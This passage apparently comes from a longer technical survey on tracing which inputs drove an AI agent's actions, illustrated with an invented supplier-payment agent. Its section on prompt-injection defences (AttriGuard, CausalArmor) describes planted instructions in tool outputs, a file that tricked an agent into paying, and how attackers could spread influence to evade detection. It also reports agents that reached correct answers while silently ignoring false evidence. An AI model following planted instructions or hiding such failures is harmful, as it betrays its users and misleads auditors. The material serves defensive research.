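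Sightline works well with a substitute, but it then detects which inputs the output appears to reflect, and these can differ from the inputs the closed model relied on. The reading model receives only the prompt and the output. Suppose one closed model takes Marlow's account number from the vendor record and another takes it from the email. Both make the same payment call from the same ten inputs, so the reading model gives them identical scores.

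### What the labels leave out

The labels have the same limit, because they record whether the output visibly reflects an input. Their definition comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs into 25 kinds of relation, such as verbatim copying, translation and yes-or-no decisions. An input counts as not reaching the output only if all the relations assigned to the pair are among these four: the model ignored the input, lacked the information to use it, lacked the tools, or refused. Doubtful cases count as reaching. For example, an input that selected the topic counts even if the output rests mostly on general knowledge.

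This leaning towards "used" helps avoid misses, but the definition still differs from dependence. A document that makes the model refuse can be labelled "not used", even though the model would have answered without it. Xu and colleagues also describe a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a context) that was labelled "ignored" but still shaped the output's style.

Another part of their study gives a rough idea of how often this matters. Three reviewers looked at 353 pairs, each with an input and a dangerous operation later in the program, such as running code or querying a database. They judged whether an attacker with full control of the input could get content through the model to that operation. This is close to asking about invariance, since it covers everything the input might say. The reviewers answered yes for four of the 30 pairs labeled "ignored". The sample is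 small, and some of those inputs may also have had other labels, but a miss rate near 13% would be far too high for payments.

In one Sightline experiment, Xu and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs and regenerated each one with the input removed and with four different substitute values. For 84 inputs labelled as used, the first substitute left the output unchanged but another value changed it. Sightline identified 67 of the 84, ContextCite 52 and leave-one-out 39. Sightline therefore missed a fifth of the inputs that a single substitution would have missed. The test leaves out every input labelled unused, so it can't show how often a record like the unstamped June invoice would have changed the output if its content had been different.

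### From these calls to an agent's

The largest of the four models has 8 billion parameters, and all of them answered without reasoning first. Today's leading agents use much larger models that write out long reasoning before they act. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that ContextCite may find no source in the context for a statement that follows from something the model has already written. For example, if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first. An agent's payment call can likewise follow from its own written reasoning. Sightline's features measure attention directly from the output to each input, so they could miss the records that the reasoning relied on.

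The models also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore has one output, and regenerating the answer reveals a shift in probabilities only if it changes which token is most probable. An email that lowers the chance of payment from 98% to 60% would leave the greedy output the same, but an agent that samples its actions would not pay in about 40% of runs, up from 2%.

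Xu and colleagues wrote their own versions of all seven rival methods, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage. Their precautions included setting every threshold by the same rule and using a stronger variant of GIF than the original. They did not run TracLLM, because it targets long contexts.

However, agents have long contexts. The 4,918 test inputs come from 2,842 places in the programs' code where a model is called, or about 1.7 inputs per call. With so few, there is little to confuse a method. The payments agent reads ten records, and a working agent may read forty or more. Many of those records will resemble the ones that mattered, as Marlow's old invoices resemble the new one.

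## Duplicated facts and facts the model already knows

Business records repeat one another, so an agent that reads forty of them will often find the same fact more than once. It will also find facts the model would have assumed anyway. In either case, removing a record can leave the action unchanged even though the fact in it mattered.

### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, counted copies of facts in two sets of questions about long documents. One set, MMLongBench-Doc, pairs questions with PDFs and marks where the evidence for each answer is. The PDFs they examined had a median length of 28 pages. They looked for *strict copies*, other places in the document that by themselves give the same value for the same thing. For example, a sentence that restates a chart's 92% is a strict copy, but "about a third" is only a loose copy of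 33%.

Of the 154 test questions that concerned a fact with a definite location, 19.5% had a strict copy outside the marked evidence. Copies were most common in documents that summarise their own contents. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the test questions with an earlier batch, 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports (54%) had a copy, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorial slides. In the second set, MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 passages that a search has already selected as relevant, much like the records an agent finds by searching. For 28% of these questions, an unmarked passage supplied a required fact by itself.

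The true rates are probably higher. Claude, a language model, did all the labelling under a written protocol and relied mainly on text searches, which can miss a value that appears only in a picture. Two people then relabelled 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. For MMLongBench-Doc, they confirmed all 15 questions that Claude had labelled as having copies, and both found copies in 2 of the 15 that it had labelled as having none. Correcting for these missed copies raises the 19.5% to between 30% and 33%, although an error rate based on 15 questions is very uncertain.

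### Covering one copy or all of them

Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies affect removal. They gave each model six pages, including the marked evidence and any copy of it, and asked the question with nothing covered, with grey boxes over the marked evidence alone, and with grey boxes over every copy they knew of. For the text-only model, they replaced the covered lines with a placeholder. The percentages below are out of the questions that the model answered correctly with nothing covered.

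| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-4B (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions with a copy | 29 | 26 | 32 | 25 |
| Still correct with the marked evidence covered (%) | 86.2 | 76.9 | 93.8 | 76.0 |
| Still correct with all copies covered (%) | 31.0 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 20.0 |
| Correct in the first case but not the second (%) | 55.2 | 46.2 | 40.6 | 56.0 |
| Still correct with a fact that has no copy covered (%) | 15.7 | 20.4 | 33.3 | 11.4 |

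For 41–56% of these answers, covering only the marked evidence suggested that the model didn't need the fact, but the model failed when every copy was covered. The samples are small and the questions were not randomly selected, but the lower end of the 95% interval is above 22% for every model. By comparison, covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers.

The setup guaranteed that a copy was present, and an agent's context may not always contain one. But among questions with a copy on another page, an ordinary keyword search returned both the marked page and a copy in its top five results about half the time.

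Some answers stayed the same even when every known copy was covered, mostly because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. GPT-6.1 Sol also kept a third of its answers about facts that supposedly had no copy. Yuan and colleagues read 19 of those cases and found that in 14 the pages still contained the fact or enough to work it out. In the other five, the model apparently recognised a public document and recalled the figure, although it couldn't answer when given no pages.

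A company would have to find the copies itself. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The model writes down the fact in the region under test, including its key numbers and names. A search then proposes other regions, and the model accepts those that establish the same fact by themselves. Covering the accepted regions reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% on three models. Covering every copy in the human-reviewed annotation reduced it to 20–24%, so the automatic method achieved 78% of that reduction.

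It still found only 55% of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer credited it with ten that the original labels missed. That is a high miss rate for deciding what to leave unchecked. When a cruder rule covered every block of text containing a key number or name, only 8–21% of answers remained. But it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were copies. The cruder rule may be better for choosing what to check, because its mistakes lead to needless checks rather than misses. It should be more precise for an account number than for a figure like 41%, which can appear many times in a report with different meanings.

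### Which copies of the account number need checking

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that removal experiments tend to mix up. The answers for Marlow's account number, which is in both the vendor record and the email, use the invented probabilities from the earlier example:

- *Is this region necessary?* No, for either document. Removing just one leaves the payment at least 92% likely.
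- *Does the answer depend on the fact?* Yes. Without either document, the probability is close to zero.
- *Which copy did the model read?* Covering the record, the email or both cannot settle this. The text-only model in the experiment kept 76% of its answers when the marked evidence was covered and 76% when only the copies were covered.

For this payment, an auditor doesn't need to know which document supplied the account number. Both documents give the account ending 4471, so if that account is Marlow's, the money goes to the right place either way. The auditor has to treat both documents as sources of the number, but can verify it once, for example by phoning Marlow on a number from the signed contract. Comparing the two documents is not enough, because a clerk may have updated the vendor record from a forged email.

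The phone call verifies only the number. If the email also says that Marlow has cancelled half the order, that sentence needs its own check. If the number is wrong, the company has to correct it in both documents before running the agent again, or the agent could take the old number from the uncorrected one. If the two documents gave different numbers, the payment call would show which number the agent used, but the auditor would need to check both to learn which was right.

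Searching for repeated text misses some of the ways an agent can get a fact. The invoice says "payable to the account you hold on file", which Yuan and colleagues would class as a pointer and not a copy, but changing that sentence could still change the payment. The purchase order lists 1,200 cartons at $7 each without giving the $8,400 total, so an agent could still work out the amount after somebody had covered "$8,400" everywhere.

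### Attribution scores when there are copies

ContextCite's random ablations sometimes remove all the copies together, so it should handle duplication better than leave-one-out. Yuan and colleagues ran it on the text-only model and found that it split the score among the copies. When a copy was present, the marked block scored about a third as much as a comparable block without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together scored about as much as a single unduplicated block. A fixed threshold could therefore exclude every copy of a fact that the answer needed.

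To test duplication, Xu and colleagues built 400 groups of prompts with zero, one or two extra copies of an input's value, plus an unrelated passage as a distractor. They kept the groups in which the value appeared in every output, and measured how often a method scored the original input above the distractor. With no extra copies, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 92.9–96.6% across four models. With two extra copies, its AUROC fell to 54.0–68.8%, as their proposition about interchangeable copies predicts.

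| Method | AUROC with two added copies (%), range over four models |
|---|---|
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0 |
| AT2 | 88.2–99.6 |
| Replacement | 88.3–91.8 |
| ContextCite | 64.9–90.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.0–68.8 |

Replacement presumably works better than deletion because changing one copy creates a contradiction in the prompt, which makes the original output less likely. Sightline uses attention, which the copies evidently didn't dilute enough to matter. Its result doesn't show that it can identify the copy the model used, because the comparison was with an unrelated passage, not another copy. But a method that flags every copy is enough for an auditor who will verify the fact once.

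Attribution tests can also under-represent duplicated facts. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for locating evidence in documents, finds the correct region by masking one element at a time and filters out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues matched the benchmark to their own labels and found that it kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with them. They didn't have the filtering logs, so they could not confirm that the filter caused the difference.

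RISE, a scoring method that Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, designed for redundant contexts, goes the wrong way for an auditor. The raw score of input C_i is

I(C_i; T | all other inputs),

the information that C_i provides about the output T once the other inputs are known. RISE then divides each raw score by the total. Suppose Marlow has two accounts that are equally likely to be in use, the vendor record and the email always give the same one, and the agent pays it. Anyone who knows what the email says learns nothing more from the record, so the record scores 0 bits. The email scores 0 for the same reason, although the two together determine one bit of the payment.

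Sengupta and colleagues prove that exact duplicates always score zero. They consider this an advantage because repeating an instruction five times shouldn't make it look five times as important. In their example, two people give the same directions to a café, and they argue that the first person should get most of the credit. But under their result, neither person gets any. The scores are also zero only if the copies never differ, whereas a company checks its records because one of them may be stale or forged.

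The RISE paper also defines a score for a group of inputs, which would give the record and the email together their full bit. The chain rule for information implies that a group never scores lower than any of its members. The group score is the version a company could use, but somebody has to identify the group first. The evidence for RISE is also thin. One test used 20 questions. Another used 30 prompts on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and RISE's reported averages in that test were identical to those of leave-one-out.

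### Facts the model already knows

Removing a record may also have no effect because the model would have made the same assumption without it. Suppose the payments agent's model has learned that businesses usually let staff pay a matched invoice of a few thousand dollars without asking a manager. The payment policy, with its $10,000 limit, confirms this. If the payment has a probability of 0.98 with the policy and 0.97 without it, leave-one-out gives the policy a score of ln 0.98 − ln 0.97 ≈ 0.01.

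Now suppose the finance director lowered the limit to $5,000 last week and the agent is working from the old policy. With the correct policy, the probability of the payment might have been 0.03. The policy's score is almost zero, yet an error in it would lead the agent to pay out $8,400 that a manager should have reviewed.

In a July 2026 study, Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores show when this is happening. They controlled what three open models knew by training them further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark with six passages, three related to the training documents and three to documents they had held back. They used the scores to predict which passages covered material the model had already learned. None of the four attribution methods did meaningfully better than chance. The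 AUC was near 0.5, and the best method labelled 52% of the passages correctly.

Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall once the model had learned the material through training. The order of the passages also changed, with an overlap of only 0.34–0.56 between the rankings before and after training, where 1 means identical. So a low score alone can't show whether a passage is irrelevant or the model already knows what it says.

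Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. That conclusion is too strong if the score is only meant to predict the effect of deleting the passage, since deletion does matter less once the model knows the fact. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence for the invariance claim. The experiment's labels record whether the training covered a passage, not which source the model used for a particular answer, so the results don't show how many low-scoring passages would have changed the answer if those passages had said something else.

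Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, come closer to measuring that because they alter facts instead of deleting them. They take a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. The model followed the passages if its new answer contains the false value, and relied on memory if it still gives the original. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory, and the rest followed the passages. Leave-one-out distinguished the two groups poorly (AUROC 0.54–0.67).

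Qwen2.5-7B stuck to the original date in 16.3% of cases when the false one was 120 to 200 years off, but in only 4.6% when it was two to five years off. This is a problem for checking, because a stale or mistyped record is usually wrong by a plausible amount. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the passages' date but added that the source seemed wrong and stated the date it remembered. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. An agent that raised such an objection would at least give somebody a reason to check the source.

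Abbas and colleagues also found that an answer read from a second copy of a fact can look like an answer from memory. In an early version of the test, they edited the passages but not their titles, some of which contained the original value. A model that read the date in a title therefore appeared to have remembered it, which made the measured share of answers from memory about twice as high. Citations did not help identify answers from memory, since 89–100% of those given by the four larger models still cited a passage.

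Evidence from inside the model is more encouraging. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal vectors to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory, and reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. But they built the training examples so that only one source was available. Either the model knew a name that the researchers had deleted from the text, or the text contained a name that the model had failed to recall. Accuracy on these examples is little evidence that the classifiers would work when a policy confirms what the model already assumes, because both sources are then available and agree.

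A general-purpose model is unlikely to have learned Marlow's account number, but it is more likely to know policies, tax rates and ordinary business practice already. For records of that kind, a company learns more by changing the content than by deleting it, provided it changes every copy at once. If the policy's limit is changed from $10,000 to $5,000, its score becomes ln 0.98 − ln 0.03 = 3.49. The new limit has to be below the $8,400 payment, because a limit of $9,000 would still allow it and the policy would again look irrelevant.

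## Rerunning agents with inputs changed

Changing the limit in the payment policy and recomputing the probability of a known payment tests one model call. But an agent makes many calls, and an altered record might lead it to search for something else, ask a question or stop. The most direct test is to rerun the agent from an earlier point with one input removed or altered and see whether it still acts the same way. This test only measures what the original action depended on, whereas the restricted rerun of Siddiqui and colleagues replaces that action.

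### One decision or the rest of the run

There are two ways to rerun an agent with an input changed. *Decision replay* keeps the rest of the history as it was, including the agent's earlier steps, and has the model generate one action again. A *full rerun* restarts from the moment the input arrived and lets the agent choose every later step.

Replaying only an agent's final decision can miss a dependency that a full rerun might reveal. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The agent included her name in its next query and found her party in a second passage. If we delete the first passage and replay only the final decision, the agent will very probably give the same answer,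 because the second passage is still in the context. In a full rerun without the first passage, the agent may never learn whose party to look up.

Decision replay therefore measures an input's *direct effect* on one action, with everything else held as it happened. A full rerun measures its *total effect*, which includes any influence through later searches and tool calls. The company needs the total effect, because a first passage naming the wrong governor would have produced a wrong answer even though decision replay makes the passage look irrelevant. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) adds that an edited history may not match the state of the world. If a forged email has already caused the agent to change the vendor record, correcting the email in the history doesn't change the record back.

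Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did full reruns of an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 comparisons. The median change was zero for the final answer, the number of relevant documents the next query found, and the number of turns. On a combined score, 36.9% of the documents had helped the agent, but nearly all of those did not help a model given only that document and the question. A method that judges documents by whether they help answer the question directly would therefore miss most of the documents that steered the search.

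But the 36.9% probably overestimates how many documents mattered. Answers were on average very slightly better after a deletion, so deletions helped about as often as they hurt, as one would expect if removing almost any text can incidentally change what the agent does. With one rerun per document, such incidental changes look the same as real dependence.

### Restoring the state, and a placebo

A rerun with changed inputs is informative only if a rerun with nothing changed would match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states, restored a copy of each, and continued the run from there. The continuation differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the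 current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed every difference. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, and the final grade never changed, so neither comparing copies nor checking the grade would have revealed the fault.

Language models also add variation. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic varies with how the server groups requests. Shah's software lets a tester replace a tool result, edit the history, force or resample an action, or switch models, and then runs the agent forward many times with simulated tools. A payments company would also need simulated tools, because otherwise each rerun could pay Marlow again.

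A placebo, meaning a set of reruns from the same point with nothing altered, controls for this variation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use one to score models that diagnose failed agent runs. They re-execute the recorded actions, verify that every tool result matches byte for byte, and then continue the run five times with a corrected action and five times with the original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates. They change an action rather than an input, but the same control works for inputs. It is needed because, of 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 succeeded in fewer than four of five restarts with the original action.

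*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a four-step example of what can go wrong without a placebo. The first and third steps affect nothing. The second retrieves a value, 0 or 1 with equal chance. The fourth copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps' values. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

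Redrawing the retrieval and everything after it gives an average outcome of 0.5, an apparent effect of −0.5. Redrawing from the useless first step gives the same apparent effect, because that rerun redraws the retrieval too. Comparing each rerun with a placebo, which keeps the step as it was and redraws only the later steps, corrects this. The first step's placebo also averages 0.5, so that step's effect is zero. The retrieval's placebo keeps the retrieved 1 and averages 0.95, so the retrieval's effect is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45.

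Mahale's own solution is to reuse the original random draws after the change. The useless steps then score exactly zero, but so does the retrieval in the one run in ten where the fourth step reverses the retrieved value. In those runs, the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel, so the outcome is 0.5 whether the retrieved value is 0 or 1. Similarly, an oddly worded email might make the agent less likely to pay but also lead it to look for a delivery note, which makes payment more likely again. Removing the email would then leave the payment unchanged, although a different email might have stopped it.

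### When the answer survives but the path changes

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested how agents handle false evidence. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly. They altered one tool output that the run had relied on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool results. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. In 87.5% of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the correct answer.

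A test that compared only final answers would therefore have classed most of these outputs as irrelevant, even though the researchers chose them because they mattered to the run. After receiving a false output, an agent can still reach the correct answer by searching again, noticing a conflict with another document, or relying on what the model already knows. The false output may have changed what the agent did next, and the correct answer now depends on whatever the agent used instead.

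Suppose a forged email gives a new account for Marlow, and the agent looks up the vendor record and pays the old account. The payment is correct only because the vendor record was right. In the experiment every later tool result was genuine, but a fraudster who can plant one false record may be able to plant another. The agent's steps before the payment can also do harm, for example if it replies to the forged email and reveals details of the order. A rerun should therefore compare every tool call that has consequences, as well as the last one.

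Reading the agent's explanation would often not have revealed the problem, because in 54.8% of the judged runs the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant outputs but usually missed fluent false ones, which are more like stale or forged business records. Recovery also depended heavily on the model, so a company that changes its model would have to repeat its tests. Across conditions, gpt-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%.

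### Replay as a check before each tool call

Two defences against prompt injection use decision replay while the agent is working. AttriGuard, by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, handles each proposed tool call as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the tool outputs so that they keep their facts but lose much of their power to give orders. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into third-person descriptions, so an order to send a document becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it.
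2. The agent's model receives the same request and the same past actions, with the rewritten outputs in place of the originals, and proposes its next calls again.
3. The original call goes ahead if the replay contains the same call. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.
4. Otherwise the software blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

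He and colleagues keep the past actions fixed because an agent running freely on the rewritten outputs soon diverges from the original run for harmless reasons, and every such difference would look like an attack.

CausalArmor, by Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, uses leave-one-out instead, and only when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending money. A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, scores the proposed call with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool output in turn. For the payments agent, with eight tool outputs, that makes ten versions, which the model can score in one batch. The system flags output S if

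Δ(S) > Δ(request) − τ,

where Δ is the leave-one-out score divided by the call's length in tokens. At the default τ = 0, it flags any output that contributes more to the call than the user's request does. A language model then removes instructions from the flagged outputs, the software hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading them, and the agent chooses again.

AttriGuard and CausalArmor were both tested on AgentDojo, but with different planted texts, so the figures below can't be used to rank them. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of attack for AttriGuard and three for CausalArmor. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks.

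| System and agent model | Attack success, before → after (%) | Tasks completed, before → after (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 0 | 57.6 → 67.4 | 2.8× |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 → 0 | 59.8 → 54.4 | 2.9× |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2 → 0.5 | 53.6 → 56.3 | 1.3× |
| CausalArmor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2 → 0.2 | 89.4 → 82.5 | 1.3× |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5 → 0.1 | 92.8 → 86.6 | 1.2× |

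The running times for AttriGuard come from runs under attack, while those for CausalArmor come from runs without an attack. Under attack, an agent with CausalArmor took 1.4 to 2 times as long as an undefended one. AttriGuard also roughly doubled the number of tokens the Llama agent processed.

False alarms reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With Llama, AttriGuard cut completed travel tasks by about 20%. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's instability over long runs, where its calls varied between the original and the replay even without an attack. Requiring exact matches lowered completed tasks from 70.6% to 64.7% with GPT-4.1-mini. Weaker rewriting raised completion to 76.5% but let through 12.2% of attacks. Attackers who know how either defence works can adapt their text to it, and neither paper offers an unconditional guarantee against them.

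These are good results for detecting planted instructions, but neither system selects the records that need checking. AttriGuard's rewriting is designed to preserve facts, so a false account number would appear in both versions and the payment would pass. AttriGuard also rewrites all the tool outputs together, so when it blocks a call, there is no way to tell which output was responsible. He and colleagues excluded tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow whatever a file says.

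CausalArmor scores each output individually, but it compares that score with the score for the user's request. In the invented payments example, removing the delivery note lowered the log-probability of the payment by 1.95. If removing the manager's request lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.001, the log-probability falls by 6.89. CausalArmor therefore doesn't flag the delivery note, although the agent would usually not have paid without it. Because CausalArmor uses leave-one-out, it also fails when the same information appears in more than one input. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence over several outputs so that none stands out. They argue that this is hard in natural language, because an attack usually needs one decisive instruction.

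Their experiments also reveal a weakness of decision replay. When they removed the planted text but left the agent's later reasoning in the context, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. In one case, a file contained the false claim that it was in "preview mode" and that a payment would unlock it. The agent had accepted this claim in its reasoning, and it made the payment even after the sanitizer had removed the instruction from the file. Replaying a decision with the agent's old reasoning in place can therefore make a record appear to have no effect when it still influences the decision through that reasoning.

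### Predicting the result of an edit

Reruns take a lot of compute, so a way to predict their results with less would help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Would this change your answer?*, using CHIVE, a system developed by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. CHIVE samples 30 responses to a prompt, and a language model looks for surprising behaviour in them. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses to each edited version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

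In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short function called randomNum(max, min) returns. After the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 did. This drop shows that the original names had misled the model, without relying on anyone's reading of the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools for interpreting the target model's internal vectors: a model trained to answer questions about them, a model that describes them in words, or a *sparse autoencoder*,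 which breaks them into labelled features.

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across a range of settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For true claims, the verbal descriptions stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. In their summary for Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence".

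The result doesn't cover ablation or the attribution methods that rely on it, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the prompt or the model, which would come close to running the experiment. Most of the prompts were also ordinary chatbot conversations, and the main tests used short responses without prior reasoning. The gap between the two thresholds also matters for selective checking. If an email lowers the chance of a payment from 98% to 60%, the 38-point shift falls between the thresholds, so a claim about the email's effect would count as neither true nor false and the test would leave it out.

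To test whether a model has special insight into its own behaviour, they also trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other model as to itself. This gives a company no reason to expect the agent, even after training, to identify the records it depended on better than an outside model would.

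### How many runs a test needs

CHIVE's 30 responses per condition are close to what a standard calculation requires for a large effect. Suppose an agent pays in 90% of runs with the original record and 60% with an altered one. The number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²,

where p = 0.9, q = 0.6, and p̄ is their average, 0.75. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level). Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the power). The result is (1.20 + 0.48)²/0.09, or about 32 runs.

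With forty records, one altered version of each and one shared set of unaltered runs make 41 conditions, or about 1,300 runs. Other designs cost more:

| Design for forty records | Runs per condition | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each record singly, 5% significance, 80% power | 32 | 1,312 |
| The same, corrected for making 40 tests | 68 | 2,788 |
| Each record singly, 20% significance, 99% power | 50 | 2,050 |
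| Every pair of records, 5% significance, 80% power | 32 | 24,992 |

The correction in the second row divides the 5% by 40, because otherwise about two of forty irrelevant records would appear to matter by chance. But for a company, missing a record that matters is the worse error. At 80% power, each test has a one in five chance of missing a record with an effect this large, so if four records have such effects, the chance of finding all four is about 41%. The third row suits selective checking better because it cuts the chance of missing each such record to 1%, though it leads to about eight needless checks if all forty records are irrelevant.

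These totals assume that all the tests can share one placebo, which works when replaying a single decision. A full rerun starts at the point where the tested record arrived, so each record needs its own placebo, and the first design then takes 2,560 runs. A clerk could verify all forty records for $240, at $6 a check. Even the cheapest design in the table saves money only if a run costs less than about 18 cents.

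Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. A fall from 98% to 95% takes about 590 runs per condition, though three wrong decisions in every hundred would be serious for payments of $8,400. If the model provides probabilities, a tester can compute the probability of a call directly instead of sampling, as CausalArmor does. However, an agent that reasons before it acts can reach the same call through many lines of reasoning, and one forward pass gives the probability of the call after only one of them.

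If another method has already chosen which records to exclude, the company can alter all of them at once. This takes two conditions, or 64 runs, regardless of the number of records. A change in the agent's behaviour would show that at least one of the records matters. No change would be weaker evidence that none of them matter, because the test covers only one combination of alterations. For example, a dispute stamp on the June invoice would stop the payment on its own, but might not if a forged email also said that the dispute was settled.

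## Labelled agent logs and evidence from deployed systems

One way to test a method is to collect logs of finished runs, mark the source of an action in each one, and count how often the method picks the marked source. This takes fewer resources than rerunning the agent. Researchers published several collections of labelled logs in 2026. Because the labels record a reader's judgement of the log rather than an effect measured by a rerun, a high score means that the method agrees with careful readers.

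### Questions about one part of an action

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* introduced A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about logged agent actions. The logs come from simulated customer-service conversations and from AgentDojo. Each question concerns one of four relations:

- *policy basis*: which rule governed the action;
- *parameter provenance*: where a value in the call, such as a reservation number, came from;
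- *failure propagation*: which earlier failure led to the action;
- *unsafe behaviour*: what in the history led to a harmful action.

Every question has exactly one marked source, the point in the log where the relevant information or rule first took effect. The labels also mark the later steps that carried it forward to the action. A typical log has 23 steps before the action, and 19 of them are neither the source nor a step that carried it forward. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people reviewed them.

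Asking a specific question about a call narrows the task, because different parts of the call have different sources. In the Marlow payment, the account number comes from the vendor record, while the permission to pay without a manager's approval comes from the payment policy. A single set of scores for the whole call mixes these two sources.

The method proposed with the benchmark builds the question into a gradient:

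1. A template turns the question into an alternative action that leaves out the part in question. For the account number, the alternative would be to act without committing to that number.
2. A small open model reads the log and chooses between the real action and the alternative. It does this twice, with the options in swapped order. J is the average difference between the two options' logits.
3. Each token i in the log gets a value a_i, the gradient norm of J for that token.
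4. The method multiplies a_i by exp(cos(e_i, q)/T), where e_i is the token's embedding, q is the average embedding of the question's main words, and T is a constant.
5. A step's score is the sum over its tokens, divided by the square root of their number so that long steps don't win by length alone.

At T = 0.1, the value chosen for two of the three models, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an equally sensitive token with a cosine of 0. But when the researchers added the components one at a time, the contrast in steps 1 and 2 improved the source ranking more than the word weighting did.

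The table gives results for 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. Because GPT-4.1 is closed, three small open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each processed its logs as stand-ins. The ranges show the spread of results across these three models.

| Method | Marked source ranked first (%) | Marked source in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 32.5–45.2 | 56.5–67.9 |
| ContextCite | 36.9–42.4 | 59.4–64.5 |
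| Temporal gain | 0.1–25.9 | 48.5–61.5 |
| Gradient with question | 37.8–57.3 | 81.0–86.9 |

The first three methods were not given the question, so they were partly performing a different task. But the last row is also discouraging for selective checking, because a company that checked the five highest-scoring items would miss the marked source for 13–19% of questions.

The full system combines the three stand-ins. If all three rank the same item first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses among their top candidates. The system identified the marked source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole log and answered directly. The 95% intervals overlap, and a current model would probably do better than Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest. Agreement among the stand-ins was only a moderate sign of correctness,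 since they agreed on 38% of questions and were wrong on 23% of those.

The averages hide large differences between the four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Ensemble (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9 | 54.3 |
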